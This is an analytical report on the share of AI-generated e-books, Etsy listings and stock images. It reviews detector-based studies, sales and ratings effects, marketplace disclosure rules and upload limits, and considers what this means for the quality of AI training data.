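Copyright and ISBN records did not show the early rise in AI-generated e-books. Registrations at the US Copyright Office barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new titles with an ISBN, the standard book number, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many self-publishing authors use neither system. The rise has since appeared in ISBN records, which list more than 3.5 million self-published American titles in 2025, 38.7% more than a year earlier.

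Reimers and Waldfogel used a sample to estimate how many of the new books contained AI text. Amazon shows only the first and last 75 pages of search results, with 16 titles per page. They picked ten of these pages at random for each category and month, which gave them about 331,000 titles (333,000 in the first version of the paper). Small categories supplied as many titles as large ones, so they weighted the sample to match the actual number of releases. From this sample they drew 48,193 books, most of them from 2023 or later, and ran a 1,000-word preview of each through a detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as AI-generated unless the detector classified its preview as fully human-written.

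| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Titles with AI text | Titles without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near zero | near zero | about 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23.1% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 33.6% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 52.7% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

(The last two columns are the releases multiplied by the shares.) By late 2025 the monthly share had passed 60%.

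Pangram flagged almost none of the 9,923 books in the sample from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write a book. It therefore rarely mistakes a human-written preview for a generated one, but this check doesn't measure how many generated previews it misses.

The other check doesn't depend on a detector. If people had gone on releasing books at the 2022 rate and AI accounted for all the growth since then, the AI share in a given year would be

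(releases that year − releases in 2022) / releases that year.

For the annual totals, the formula gives 27% for 2023, 30% for 2024 and 58% for 2025, close to what Pangram found. The agreement would be weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy if many established authors had switched to AI without publishing more, because the formula doesn't count their generated books. But a detector that missed half of the generated books in 2025 would have produced a gap much larger than five percentage points.

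### Ratings, stars and prices

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for the sample, so they used the number of Amazon ratings instead, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. In an older set of e-books with sales estimates, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales was about 0.6 from seven months after release.

AI books were expected to receive about 61% fewer ratings after six years on sale than other books in the same category and month. Their average star rating was 4.22, compared with 4.46 for the other books. They cost about $8 on average, compared with $16, and had worse sales ranks.

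Some of the new titles have hardly any readers. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel described an author whose 456 titles in eight small subcategories had collected 37 ratings in total. Such an author adds 456 books when the share is measured by titles, but almost nothing when it is measured by sales.

Most of the gap in ratings reflects differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. Authors who first published after 2022 used it in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used it more. Reimers and Waldfogel separated the effect of the author from the effect of AI with a smaller sample that included several books by the same author. In 2025, a typical AI book in that sample had just under 80% fewer ratings than a typical book without AI text. When they compared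 books by the same author, the AI book had about 29% fewer. The gap between AI books and others narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

"Quality" in this work means whatever makes people buy a book. A dull but accurate manual on beekeeping would rank low, although it might be more useful for training a language model than a popular thriller.

### The estimated gain to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated what the extra books were worth to readers, and their estimate shrank sharply after the first version of the paper. They measured *consumer surplus*, the value people get from books beyond what they pay. In their model each reader chooses one book or none, and the value of a set of books is proportional to

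ln(1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)).

Here δ is the appeal of a single book, calculated from its ratings, and the sum runs over all the books in the set. The number σ, between 0 and 1, describes how much a new book draws readers from other books rather than from other pastimes. If σ is high, most readers of a new thriller would otherwise have read a different thriller, so the new one adds little.

In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel compared two hypothetical markets without using a detector. In one, every existing book came from the pre-AI years 2020 to 2022, and in the other, every book came from 2023 to 2025. If the later period had produced no more books than the earlier one, surplus would have fallen by 13%, because the average book was less popular. With the actual rise from 3.6 million to 6.7 million books, surplus rose by 21%, and if output had tripled, it would have risen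 by 53%. They summarised this as a long-run gain of "a quarter to a half".

In May 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the paper, published a digest of it titled *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. According to the digest, the same increase in books raised surplus by only about 5%, and a tripling would raise it by about 10%. The digest does not explain the change.

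In the revision of the paper from the same month, Reimers and Waldfogel made a narrower comparison, between the value of all of a given year's releases and the value of only those without AI text. They estimated that including the releases with AI text raised the value by 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on σ. In the abstract of the latest revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they write that AI books raised surplus "only modestly" and give no percentage.

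Part of this fall is because the first estimate covers the whole stock of books in a distant future, while the later one covers a single year's releases. The drop from 21% to 5% is harder to justify, because the number of books in that comparison stayed the same. This suggests that the result depends heavily on modelling choices.

The positive gain is not very informative, because in this formula adding a book to the set always raises its value, even if the book is dreadful. The model leaves out the effort of searching through three million new titles and the harm to a reader who buys a guide to edible plants with the wrong photographs. Its useful result is that the gain is small compared with the number of books that produced it.

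### Self-published novels that sell

Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and three co-authors, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, studied how AI books affect other books. They looked at self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction. About 60% of their sample is romance.

They began with all the self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and dropped those that had never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million by sales rank, since such books sell almost no copies. They then drew a random sample of 15,000 from the rest, in proportion to genre and release date, which was as many as they could afford to run through the detector. Removing titles without usable sales data left 14,419.

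For each novel they obtained the whole text, by writing to the author, borrowing the book from a library or buying it. They split it into chapters and ran these through a newer version of Pangram, which divides text into short passages and labels each one. A novel's score is the percentage of passages with any label other than "Human Written", so a passage that a person wrote and a model reworked may count towards it. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a novel as having "substantial" AI text if the score is above 25%. They also give the results for other cutoffs:

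| Share of the novel flagged | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 37.1% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| More than 10% | 24.9% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The sales and revenue are those of each book's launch period, which covers pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

These figures give *k*, the ratio of a generated item's sales to another item's, which is missing for Adobe Stock. Novels with substantial AI text made up 20% of the catalogue but 12.1% of sales, so *k* is about 0.55, meaning that they sold a little over half as many copies as other novels on average. They made up 10% of the best-selling 5% of the sample.

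The 12.1% is an average over more than three years. Novels with substantial AI text rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. A few have done very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books dilute the market, meaning they spread readers' money over more titles. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Both multiples start from a very small base, however, because the data contain no books from before 2023, so the first quarter includes only novels less than three months old. If authors had released the same number of novels in each of the 13 quarters, the cumulative total would have grown 13-fold even without AI.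 It grew 38.3-fold, so the average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first.

The comparison between 19.2 and 8.9 has a similar weakness. Books attract most of their readers soon after release, and by 2026 many of the novels on sale were two or three years old. Revenue per title would have fallen somewhat in any catalogue that aged this way.

A better comparison uses only the launch period, so that every novel has the same time to sell. Between the novels of 2023 and those of 2025, revenue per selling title fell in six of the eight genre groups. Among novels with no AI text it fell in seven of the eight, so poor sales of novels with AI text are not the only cause of the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common. In that group, revenue per selling title rose 35% among novels without AI text. This pattern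 fits the dilution argument, but there are only eight genre groups, they differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational.

The sales data came from one of the five biggest publishers, whose panel tracks about 500,000 e-books and at least 95% of the copies sold each day. Large publishers compete with self-published novels and have a stake in how courts treat AI training, a question that Chakrabarty and colleagues address directly. The panel is unlikely to have favoured one kind of novel over another, though, because the researchers chose the sample without looking at the text and did the AI detection themselves. Their contract forbids them to publish the panel, so other researchers can't repeat the sales analysis.

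Neither team relied on authors' admissions, though a few authors are open about using AI. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* mentions Bill Johns, who told *The New York Times* that ChatGPT had written all 445 of the books he had on sale at Amazon. The other AI authors in these counts were identified only by Pangram.

### Why one team found half and the other a fifth

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
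|---|---|---|
| Books | English-language e-books in all 30 categories | Self-published genre novels with some sales |
| Headline period | 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text examined | 1,000-word preview | Whole novel |
| Counted as AI | Any flagged text | More than 25% flagged |
| Result | 52.7% | 20.0% |

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from the periods they cover. The 52.7% is for 2025 alone, when the share was highest, while the 20% covers more than three years, including early 2023, when AI novels were rare. Of the 6.68 million books released from 2023 to 2025, 2.65 million, or 40%, were AI books.

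The threshold for calling something an AI book explains most of the remaining difference. Reimers and Waldfogel count a book if any of its text is flagged, and under that rule the share of novels counted as AI books rises from 20% to 37%.

So the like-for-like figures are 40% and 37%. They are this close partly by luck, because other differences between the studies have opposite effects on the figures.

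Checking whole novels instead of previews identifies more books with AI text, since an author may write the opening and use a chatbot for later chapters. It also shows how much of each book a model wrote. Roughly five in six of the previews that Pangram flagged were entirely AI text. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reported that among nearly 1,000 novels with any AI text, fewer than one in five were more than 90% AI. Novelists, at least in genre fiction, evidently mix their own writing with a model's more often than the previews suggest.

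Estimates of the share of e-books generated by AI are lower when they are based on fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel found that romance and general fiction were among the five categories with the smallest AI shares, while travel, computing and business had the largest.

Leaving out books that don't sell also lowers the estimate. Of the books from 2023 to 2025 that Reimers and Waldfogel checked for AI text, 38% had no sales rank in April 2026. AI books sell worse, so they must be over-represented among the unranked books. Chakrabarty and colleagues had removed most unranked titles before they started.

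The right figure depends on what counts as a generated book. The "any" figures come closest to Amazon's definition, which includes heavily edited AI text. If a generated book is one that a model mostly wrote, the best figure for genre fiction is 15%, and there is none for non-fiction. Companies that sell detectors have reported even higher shares in single categories, but they profit when publishers worry about AI text. Originality.AI, for example, found that 63% of more than 2,000 recent religious books on Amazon were probably AI-written, a finding Rogelberg also reported.

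### What readers suspect

Readers get no label either, and some say in their reviews that a machine must have written the book. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. He had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship, from 1 to 10, and checked 50 of the scores by hand.

Thirty-eight of the reviews (4.4%) had a score of 5 or more. The suspicion was most common for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviewers voiced it, all about the same three titles. Gardening came next, at 5.7%. One gardening reviewer complained that the author did not exist and that the book had photographs of the wrong plants.

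Most reviewers had weaker grounds than that. Of the 36 accusations whose reasons Dibia could classify, eight were based on prose style and seven on shallow content, while seven included no evidence. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, which no chatbot could have written. Reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content blamed AI more often when the book was about AI or machine learning (13%) than when it was about history, self-help or gardening (4.4%).

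These percentages don't measure how many books are generated. Dibia sampled only bestsellers and, for each one, the critical reviews that customers had found most helpful, plus extra one-star reviews. Many readers of a generated book may also never suspect it. The study does show that a developer couldn't use reviews to separate human books from generated ones, except perhaps where several reviewers independently cite solid evidence such as an invented author. Sales rank wouldn't help either, since the bestsellers that attracted suspicion ranked no worse than the others.

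### What a developer would get

Buyers of the 14,419 novels were not told whether any of them contained AI text. A company that licenses pictures from Adobe could ask for the contributors' declarations, but one that buys novels gets only the text and the author's name, which may be one of several pen names. Coral Hart, for example, reportedly published more than 200 AI-assisted romances under 21 names in one year.

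The publication date is the only free clue to whether an e-book contains AI text. Pangram found almost none in previews from before 2023, so a developer could exclude every e-book published from 2023 on. Going by the annual totals above, that would also exclude about four million e-books in which Pangram found no AI text, including nearly everything written about recent events.

The share of AI text matters more for training than the share of AI titles, because a model learns from words. The cutoffs that Chakrabarty and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of that share in novels. About 7% of the novels were more than 90% AI, another 8% were between 50% and 90%, and so on down to the 12% with only a trace. Taking the lowest value in each band gives an average of about 12% AI text per novel, and taking the highest gives about 19%. If the novels are of similar length, roughly the same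 share of all the words in recent self-published genre fiction was written or processed by a model. No such estimate exists for travel guides or computing manuals, where the share of AI titles is larger and factual mistakes do more harm.

A developer who collected only the best-selling 5% of novels would halve the share with substantial AI text, from 20% in the full sample to 10%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare wording that the novels share with existing books. They define a rare expression as a run of at least five words that occurs in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the web (a token is a word or part of a word). One of their examples is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". They then calculated the share of a novel's words that belong to at least one such expression, excluding the novel itself from the Google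 Books index.

| Group | Words in rare expressions |
|---|---|
| 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text | 45.0% |
| 50 top-earning novels with no AI text | 37.7% |
| 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| 200 top-earning novels with no AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 books that won or were nominated for literary prizes | 19.1% |

Among the 200 top-earning AI-heavy novels, the proportion rose by 7.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in revenue. It showed no clear trend among novels with no AI text. The difference between the two trends is uncertain (*p* = 0.063), so the link with revenue is weaker evidence than the gap between the groups.

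Krass writes that the most successful AI novels derived nearly half their text from such expressions and calls the degree of copying high. But human authors of popular romances reach 38% by the same measure, presumably without copying, because people who write about racing hearts sometimes use the same five words. The difference associated with AI is four to seven points. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that they measure overlap and can't show that any passage was copied from a particular book. They also note that a rare expression need not be human-written, so some of the matches could be with other generated novels in Google Books.

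Researchers who worry about model collapse expect generated data to lose rare material, yet the generated novels here contain more rare wording than the human ones. Both can be true, because a model may repeatedly reproduce some unusual phrases from its training books while forgetting many others. A later model trained on the resulting novels would then see those phrases far more often than readers did before 2023. Testing this would require counting how often the same rare expressions recur across different AI novels, which the coverage figures don't measure. A filter for duplicates might not catch the repetition, because each phrase is only a few words long and the text around it is new.

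AI isn't the only influence on variety. The gap between the prize-listed books and the human-written bestsellers is 18 points, several times the gap between those bestsellers and the AI-heavy ones. By this measure, a developer who replaced literary fiction with popular romance would lose more originality than one who replaced human-written romance with generated romance.

### What would settle the share

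Amazon has the full text of every book it sells through Kindle Direct Publishing, along with the author's declaration of any AI-generated content. It could publish monthly counts and sales of declared titles by category without naming any author. If it also ran a detector on the complete books and reported the share of words flagged, comparing the declared and detected figures would give a rough estimate of how many authors don't declare AI-generated content.

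Without Amazon's help, the simplest step would be to apply both methods to the same books. Researchers could take 2,000 random titles from Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, obtain the full text, and run the detector on both the previews and the whole books with the same cutoffs. That would replace the rough reconciliation above with a measured one and produce the first estimate of how much of each non-fiction book is generated.

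The full-text method also needs to be tested on old novels. A detector has many more chances to make a mistake in a whole novel than in a preview, and these mistakes are most likely to affect the "any AI text" group. Novels without flagged text accounted for nearly all sales in early 2023, which suggests that such mistakes are uncommon. Running the method on 1,000 self-published novels from before 2022 would show directly how many human-written novels it puts in that group.

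AI-generated books that detectors miss are the harder problem. Dibia cites an experiment with literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the text that a model produced from an ordinary prompt, but only 3% of the text from a model given extra training on a particular author's work. If the more professional AI authors use models with this extra training, every figure in this section is too low, especially for the books that sell. To find out, researchers could randomly select authors who have published since 2023 and pay them for their drafts and file version histories. The researchers would have to count refusals separately, as with Adobe's contributors.

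## What is known about craft marketplaces

No published study has estimated how many of the goods on Etsy or any of its rivals are AI-generated. Researchers can find generated images on Adobe Stock with its search filter, and they can run the text of an e-book through a detector. Craft listings are harder to classify because they usually combine a picture, a description and a physical object, and a seller can generate one of these and make the others by hand.

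The nearest thing to a count comes from *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), which used more than six million Etsy listings from November 2025 to study whether product descriptions had changed in ways that steer AI shopping assistants. To check that chatbot-written descriptions did not explain the results, Frey and Ethayarajh ran a commercial detector on a sample. It marked none of 2,295 listings from before ChatGPT's release as mostly AI-written, and fewer than 4% of 2,256 later ones.

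The clean result on the older listings means that the detector's false positive rate on such text is probably below 0.2%. But the 4% covers only descriptions that a model mostly wrote, so a listing counts as human-written if the seller generates a poster and types two lines about it.

### What a seller can generate

| Generated part | Example | What a developer would copy |
|---|---|---|
| The design | A poster of a fox, sold as a download | A generated picture, correctly described |
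| The listing picture | A real mug in an invented kitchen | A true mug in a false setting |
| The description | A chatbot's text about a real necklace | A real photograph with a machine-written caption |
| The object itself | A crocheted raccoon that nobody has crocheted | A false picture, described as a real thing |

A listing can belong in several rows. The distinction between these uses matters because Etsy permits some of them and they affect a training set in different ways.

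### Etsy's rules

Etsy allows four categories of goods under the Creativity Standards it introduced in July 2024. "Made by a seller" covers physical items that the seller makes by hand or with personal or computerised tools. "Designed by a seller" covers original designs that another company prints or manufactures, or that buyers download. "Handpicked" items include vintage goods at least 20 years old, natural finds such as shells, and themed gift baskets. "Sourced" items are mainly craft and party supplies. Etsy shows the category on the listing page and assigns it from information the seller provides, as a spokesperson confirmed to Modern Retail (*Sellers are cautiously optimistic about Etsy’s new labeling policy*, 2024).

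Etsy places "seller-prompted AI creations" in its "designed by" category and gives a custom portrait of a buyer's pet as an example. The seller must write the prompt and disclose the use of AI in the item's description. Hand-drawn and generated pictures can therefore carry the same label, with only the free-text disclosure to distinguish them, which makes generated items harder to count than on Adobe Stock. Putting the disclosure in the description may help AI developers, though, because a crawler that copies the description also copies the disclosure, if the seller wrote one.

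Etsy's standards, last updated in June 2025, have a separate rule for physical items that sellers produce at home with a laser printer, a 3D printer or a cutting machine. These items must follow the seller's own original design, so an item printed from a stranger's downloaded file does not qualify. The standards do not specify whether an AI-generated drawing counts as the seller's original design. Since Etsy accepts images that sellers generate with prompts as their creations elsewhere, a tumbler with a generated drawing could plausibly appear as "made by a seller".

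Under Etsy's *Listing Image Requirements* of July 2024, sellers had to use original photographs of the finished product, with some exceptions. For example, a seller who had another company print a design on mugs could show a stock mock-up.

Etsy tightened its listing photo rules on 22 October 2026. Most listings now need at least one unaltered photograph of the actual item against a real background. Morton (2026), in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*, explains that sellers may not crop that photograph or adjust its exposure. They may still add AI-edited pictures that represent the item accurately. Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) lists exceptions for digital products, print-on-demand goods and customised items. Digital and print-on-demand goods are the easiest to generate with AI, so the photo rule is weakest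 where generated designs are likely to be most common.

In the same announcement, Etsy banned listings that bots create without human involvement. It also banned AI-generated functional guides outright, such as knitting and crochet patterns, recipes and woodworking plans, because buyers may not discover a mistake until they have spent hours following the instructions. A listing for a pattern must show a real item that somebody made by following it. Rijo (2026) noted in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* that Etsy's post gave no date for the new requirements to take effect.

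Sataua (2026), in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*, reported that terms Etsy published on 26 October allowed the company and its partners to train AI on members' content. After protests, Etsy revised the terms, effective 16 December. The company and its partners may still train AI on the content, but not to make copies of sellers' products.

Other craft sites offer little to compare with this. LoveCrafts sells patterns, and its *Disclosure of AI Use (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) requires designers to declare AI used in any part of one, including the charts and photographs. Etsy is now stricter on patterns, since LoveCrafts requires only disclosure. Another rival, Fybe, opened to vendors in August 2026, while sellers were complaining about generated listings on Etsy. A site that could enforce a ban on generated goods would be a valuable source of craft pictures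 for developers.

### What the removal figures count

Etsy's removals of listings under its handmade rules more than quadrupled in 2022, according to its *2022 Transparency Report*, and quadrupled again in 2023, according to the *2023 Transparency Report*. They rose another 22% in 2024, when the Creativity Standards replaced the old Handmade Policy. Together, these increases mean that Etsy removed roughly 20 times as many listings under these rules in 2024 as in 2021.

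Etsy's removal figures don't measure how many generated goods are listed. The company's *2024 Transparency Report* (2025) attributes the surge in overall removals in 2023 largely to better automated detection, and says enforcement of the Creativity Standards in 2024 focused on people reselling mass-produced items. A poster that its seller discloses as AI-generated breaks no rule, so it would not appear in the figures. Some removals are also mistakes. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Sellers Feel Caught Between Dropshippers and Enforcers* describes sellers who felt stuck between Etsy's takedown bots and the mass merchandise the bots were supposed to catch.

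Etsy's 2024 report gives counts for some kinds of removal, including about 832,000 listings removed after infringement complaints, but only percentages for the Creativity Standards. In its 2025 report, Etsy named the misleading use of AI imagery as a new kind of abuse and said it had expanded detection with language models (quoted in Steiner, *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations*, 2026). It also began giving sellers more detailed reasons for removals (*New ways to navigate listing removals*, 2026). Etsy must therefore already sort removals by reason, and could publish the number that involved AI.

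### Reports from buyers and sellers

The Craft Industry Alliance, a trade body, made one of the few counts. Before Etsy had a clear policy on AI-generated goods, its writer searched the site for "crochet pattern raccoon" and judged three of the top eight results to be definitely AI-generated. Even if the eight had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9% to 76%. They were the top results of one search, so they show what a buyer saw that week but very little about the whole catalogue.

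Etsy told sellers in October 2026 that many active buyers could not tell which items involved AI, and that this was one of the top three barriers to shopping there more often, which Morton calls a notable admission. This is evidence of buyers' suspicion, which can spread faster than the goods themselves. *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026) reports that active buyers fell from about 93 million in 2023 to 86.5 million at the end of 2025, and describes resold factory goods as part of the same loss of trust. It also reports a recovery, but this happened in the quarter before Etsy announced its October rules, so the rules can't have caused it.

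Shopifreaks' *Etsy sellers flee over AI-generated listings and unenforced disclosure rules* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, includes two sellers' accounts of falling sales. An artist in Boulder cleared $40,000 in 2021 from custom watercolours of pets. Her sales fell 30% in 2022 and another 50% the year after, as cheaper AI portraits rose above hers in the search results. An illustrator in the United Kingdom reported a 98% fall in a single year.

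These accounts are good evidence that particular people lost most of their income, but weaker evidence about the cause. Pet portraits are an obvious thing to make with an image generator, but image generators reached the public only in the second half of 2022, so they can hardly explain all of that year's 30%. Reporters also hear mostly from sellers who have done badly. The number of active sellers grew 6.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 5.8 million, and nobody outside Etsy knows how many of the new sellers offer generated goods.

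Some sellers leave for reasons unrelated to competition from AI-generated goods. Sataua reported that Aaron Millard, a Canadian artist who sells greeting cards, closed his shop after eight years and 11,200 sales because of the new terms on AI training.

### Pictures of things nobody made

The most useful reporting for judging training data concerns goods that don't match their pictures. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) describes complaints from 2024 about crochet patterns that produced plush toys nothing like the listing image, which buyers suspected was AI-generated. The Fashion Institute of Technology's *Beware of AI-Generated Fake Etsy Products* warns its community about the same trick with knitting patterns, design plans and recipes. It adds that buyers cannot get refunds for downloads, which makes these goods attractive to fraudsters.

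In a hypothetical example, a crawler collects an AI-generated listing that pairs a picture of a crocheted raccoon with the text "Crochet raccoon, beginner level, cotton yarn, 25 cm tall". The text describes a physical object that doesn't exist. If the stitches in the picture run in directions no hook could produce, a model trained on the pair learns that beginner's crochet looks like this.

The false raccoon picture is worse for a training set than a generated poster. The poster's caption is true, because the poster really is a picture of a fox. Its seller can disclose the use of AI and still make the sale, whereas the raccoon's seller needs buyers to believe the raccoon is real and so has a strong reason not to disclose it. The usual filters are unlikely to help. A filter that discards pictures that don't match their captions may well pass the false raccoon, because the picture was generated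 to fit those words. It might even score the picture higher than a dim phone photograph of a real one.

The errors could also reinforce one another. Amateur photographers make varied mistakes, but sellers who use the same few generators may upload images with similar impossible stitches. Better generators will remove the visible faults, which may be enough for training a model that only has to draw convincing crochet, but the images still won't accurately show what the pattern makes.

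The pattern's text can mislead a language model too. For example, the instruction "two single crochet, then an increase, six times" uses 18 stitches and produces 24. A program can check that arithmetic, but not whether the finished toy will look like a raccoon.

The harm depends on how common such listings are and how many real pictures the developer has. A few thousand fake pictures of crocheted toys may barely affect a general image generator trained on a great many real ones. The same number of fakes would have a much larger effect on its images of a craft with few photographs online, such as bobbin lace.

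Misleading listings also predate image generators and don't require them. Sataua describes a buyer who paid $4.38 for picnic table plans and received a cedar industry group's free instructions for a different table. The listing's photograph belonged to a furniture company that had not permitted its use. It is unclear whether AI played any part. A developer who copied the listing as training data would have had a real photograph of a table paired with the wrong plans.

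### How to measure the share

The easiest step is to count the declarations. A program could search millions of descriptions for them, and people could check a few hundred of the matches. Frey and Ethayarajh can't pass on their six million listings, but Bright Data, which supplied them, could provide them to other researchers. The count would be a minimum, like the Adobe Stock figures.

A proper estimate of how common AI-generated listings are needs a random sample. Researchers could draw 600 listings from each of four groups: downloadable art, patterns and other guides, printed goods such as mugs, and handmade objects. That would give a margin of error of about four percentage points for each group. They would weight the groups by size to get a figure for the whole site. For each listing, they would record separately whether the design, picture, description and object appeared to be AI-generated.

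For the design and the picture they would need an image detector, and they would have to correct for its mistakes. If *p* is the share of items it flags, *t* the share of generated items it catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

true share = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a detector catches 80% of generated pictures, wrongly flags 5% of the others and flags 30% of the sample, the true share of generated pictures would be one third. Researchers could estimate the false-positive rate from listings made before 2022, as Frey and Ethayarajh did for text. They would need copies archived at the time, because sellers can replace the pictures in old listings.

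Researchers can check whether a listed object exists without a detector. Etsy lets buyers attach photographs to reviews, so researchers could compare those photographs with the listing. They would have to order items that had no reviews, which are probably the ones most in need of checking. Buying 600 downloads at $5 each would cost $3,000. Testing patterns would take more work. Experienced crocheters and knitters could follow 100 randomly chosen patterns and photograph the results, which would show, to within about ten percentage points, what share of patterns produce the pictured item.

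A November 2025 sample would also serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of the October 2026 rules, if Bright Data kept the pictures. Researchers who repeated the exercise a year after the rules took effect would have to examine all the pictures in a listing, because Etsy asks for only one unaltered photograph and a crawler may copy every picture.

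## How marketplaces detect, label and limit generated goods

So far, outsiders have counted generated goods by relying on sellers' declarations or running a detector on whatever they could obtain. Marketplaces are better placed to identify them because they hold the original files and sellers' sales histories, and can ask for proof before listing anything. Adobe and Amazon have mostly asked sellers for a declaration and limited how much each can upload.

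### Asking the seller

Adobe Stock contributors declare a generated image by switching on "Created using generative AI tools" in the file's metadata panel. The search filter behind Kneschke's and Bauernschmitt's counts depends on this declaration. Adobe's guidelines also require it for some photographs edited with Photoshop's generative tools, for example if the photographer added a dog to an empty beach or recoloured the main subject. Removing a distracting stranger doesn't require a declaration. A customer who filters out generated images can therefore still get photographs that a model has partly altered, even if every contributor is honest.

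The declaration is easy to lose outside the site, partly because Adobe's *Submit generative AI content* tells contributors to leave the words "generative AI" out of the title. This makes sense for a shop whose customers search by subject, but the title is the text that a crawler is most likely to keep.

It is difficult to prove that a contributor failed to label an image as AI-generated. In the forum thread *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung*, the photographer who complained about unlabelled images posted a close-up of a honey bee that had appeared in a search limited to photographs. One experienced member saw no difference between it and their own bee pictures. Another ran it through four detectors, which all classified it as not AI-generated, though one suggested that AI might have been used in editing. The photographer responded by counting the bee's legs. Adobe could have settled the matter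 by asking the contributor for the camera file.

Amazon's rule dates from 6 September 2023. The Bookseller reported at the time that it applied to new titles and to existing ones that authors edited and republished, so an older book that has not been republished since then needs no declaration. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies with the live page and found the AI section unchanged since 20 September 2023. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

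Amazon may have begun enforcing its AI disclosure rule more strictly without changing the wording. *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now*, by Writeo, another software company, says tougher enforcement began in April 2026 and warns that Amazon can remove undeclared titles without notice. Amazon's guidelines don't mention such a change, but they allow the company to reject or remove books that break the rules and to request more information before a book goes on sale. Authors can appeal.

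Buyers still don't see the declaration, according to Writeo, and Amazon doesn't promise them a label in its guidelines. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed AI use to buyers, although a fifth had substantial AI text. Nobody outside Amazon knows what the novelists declared to the company, so this doesn't show that they lied to it.

Authors have reasons not to disclose AI use publicly. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the prolific romance author Coral Hart told the *Guardian* she advises others not to disclose it. It also reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use. Rogelberg reported that Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after its author, Mia Ballard, was accused of using AI, which she denied.

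Because Amazon hides its labels from shoppers, authors lose no sales by answering honestly, whereas Adobe contributors who tick the box disappear from every search that excludes generated images. If Amazon showed its declarations, buyers would learn more, but more authors would probably stop making them. Amazon's arrangement could therefore be better for a developer who only needs the labels to be accurate, provided that Amazon shared the answers.

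### Limits on uploads

Removing bad items one at a time is slow. NPR's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* reported that Marie Arana found a "summary" of her book *LatinoLand* on Amazon the day after publication. Its supposed author, Clara Bailey, had published several such summaries, which disappeared from Amazon after NPR asked about them. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, said that by the time Amazon finds such sellers, they have made some money and moved on.

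A cap on new titles slows people who publish generated books, whether or not anyone recognises the books as generated. Amazon first lowered its limit in September 2023, to three new titles a day, according to Publishers Weekly. Amazon said then that it had not yet seen a spike in publishing numbers. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the limit fell to ten titles in 2025, and to two titles per format per week from 21 September 2026. An author can still publish the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardcovers in a week.

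| Limit | Most new e-books in a year |
|---|---|
| Three a day (2023) | 1,095 |
| Ten a week (2025) | 520 |
| Two a week (September 2026) | 104 |

Under Amazon's current cap, the author Reimers and Waldfogel found with 456 titles would need more than four years to publish them. Hart's 370 novels since 2025 average nearly four a week, about twice what the cap allows. But on the help page that mentions the limit, *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?*, Amazon invites authors who regularly create many titles to ask for an exception.

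The cap could have little effect on the total number of new e-books. Reimers and Waldfogel counted 3.08 million in 2025, or roughly 59,000 a week. About 30,000 authors publishing two a week could supply all of them, so the cap restrains the heaviest uploaders but doesn't limit how many people use a chatbot to write one book a month. Amazon's announcement mentioned "a positive publishing experience for all authors" but not AI. The connection with generated books is Holloway's interpretation, though a reasonable one.

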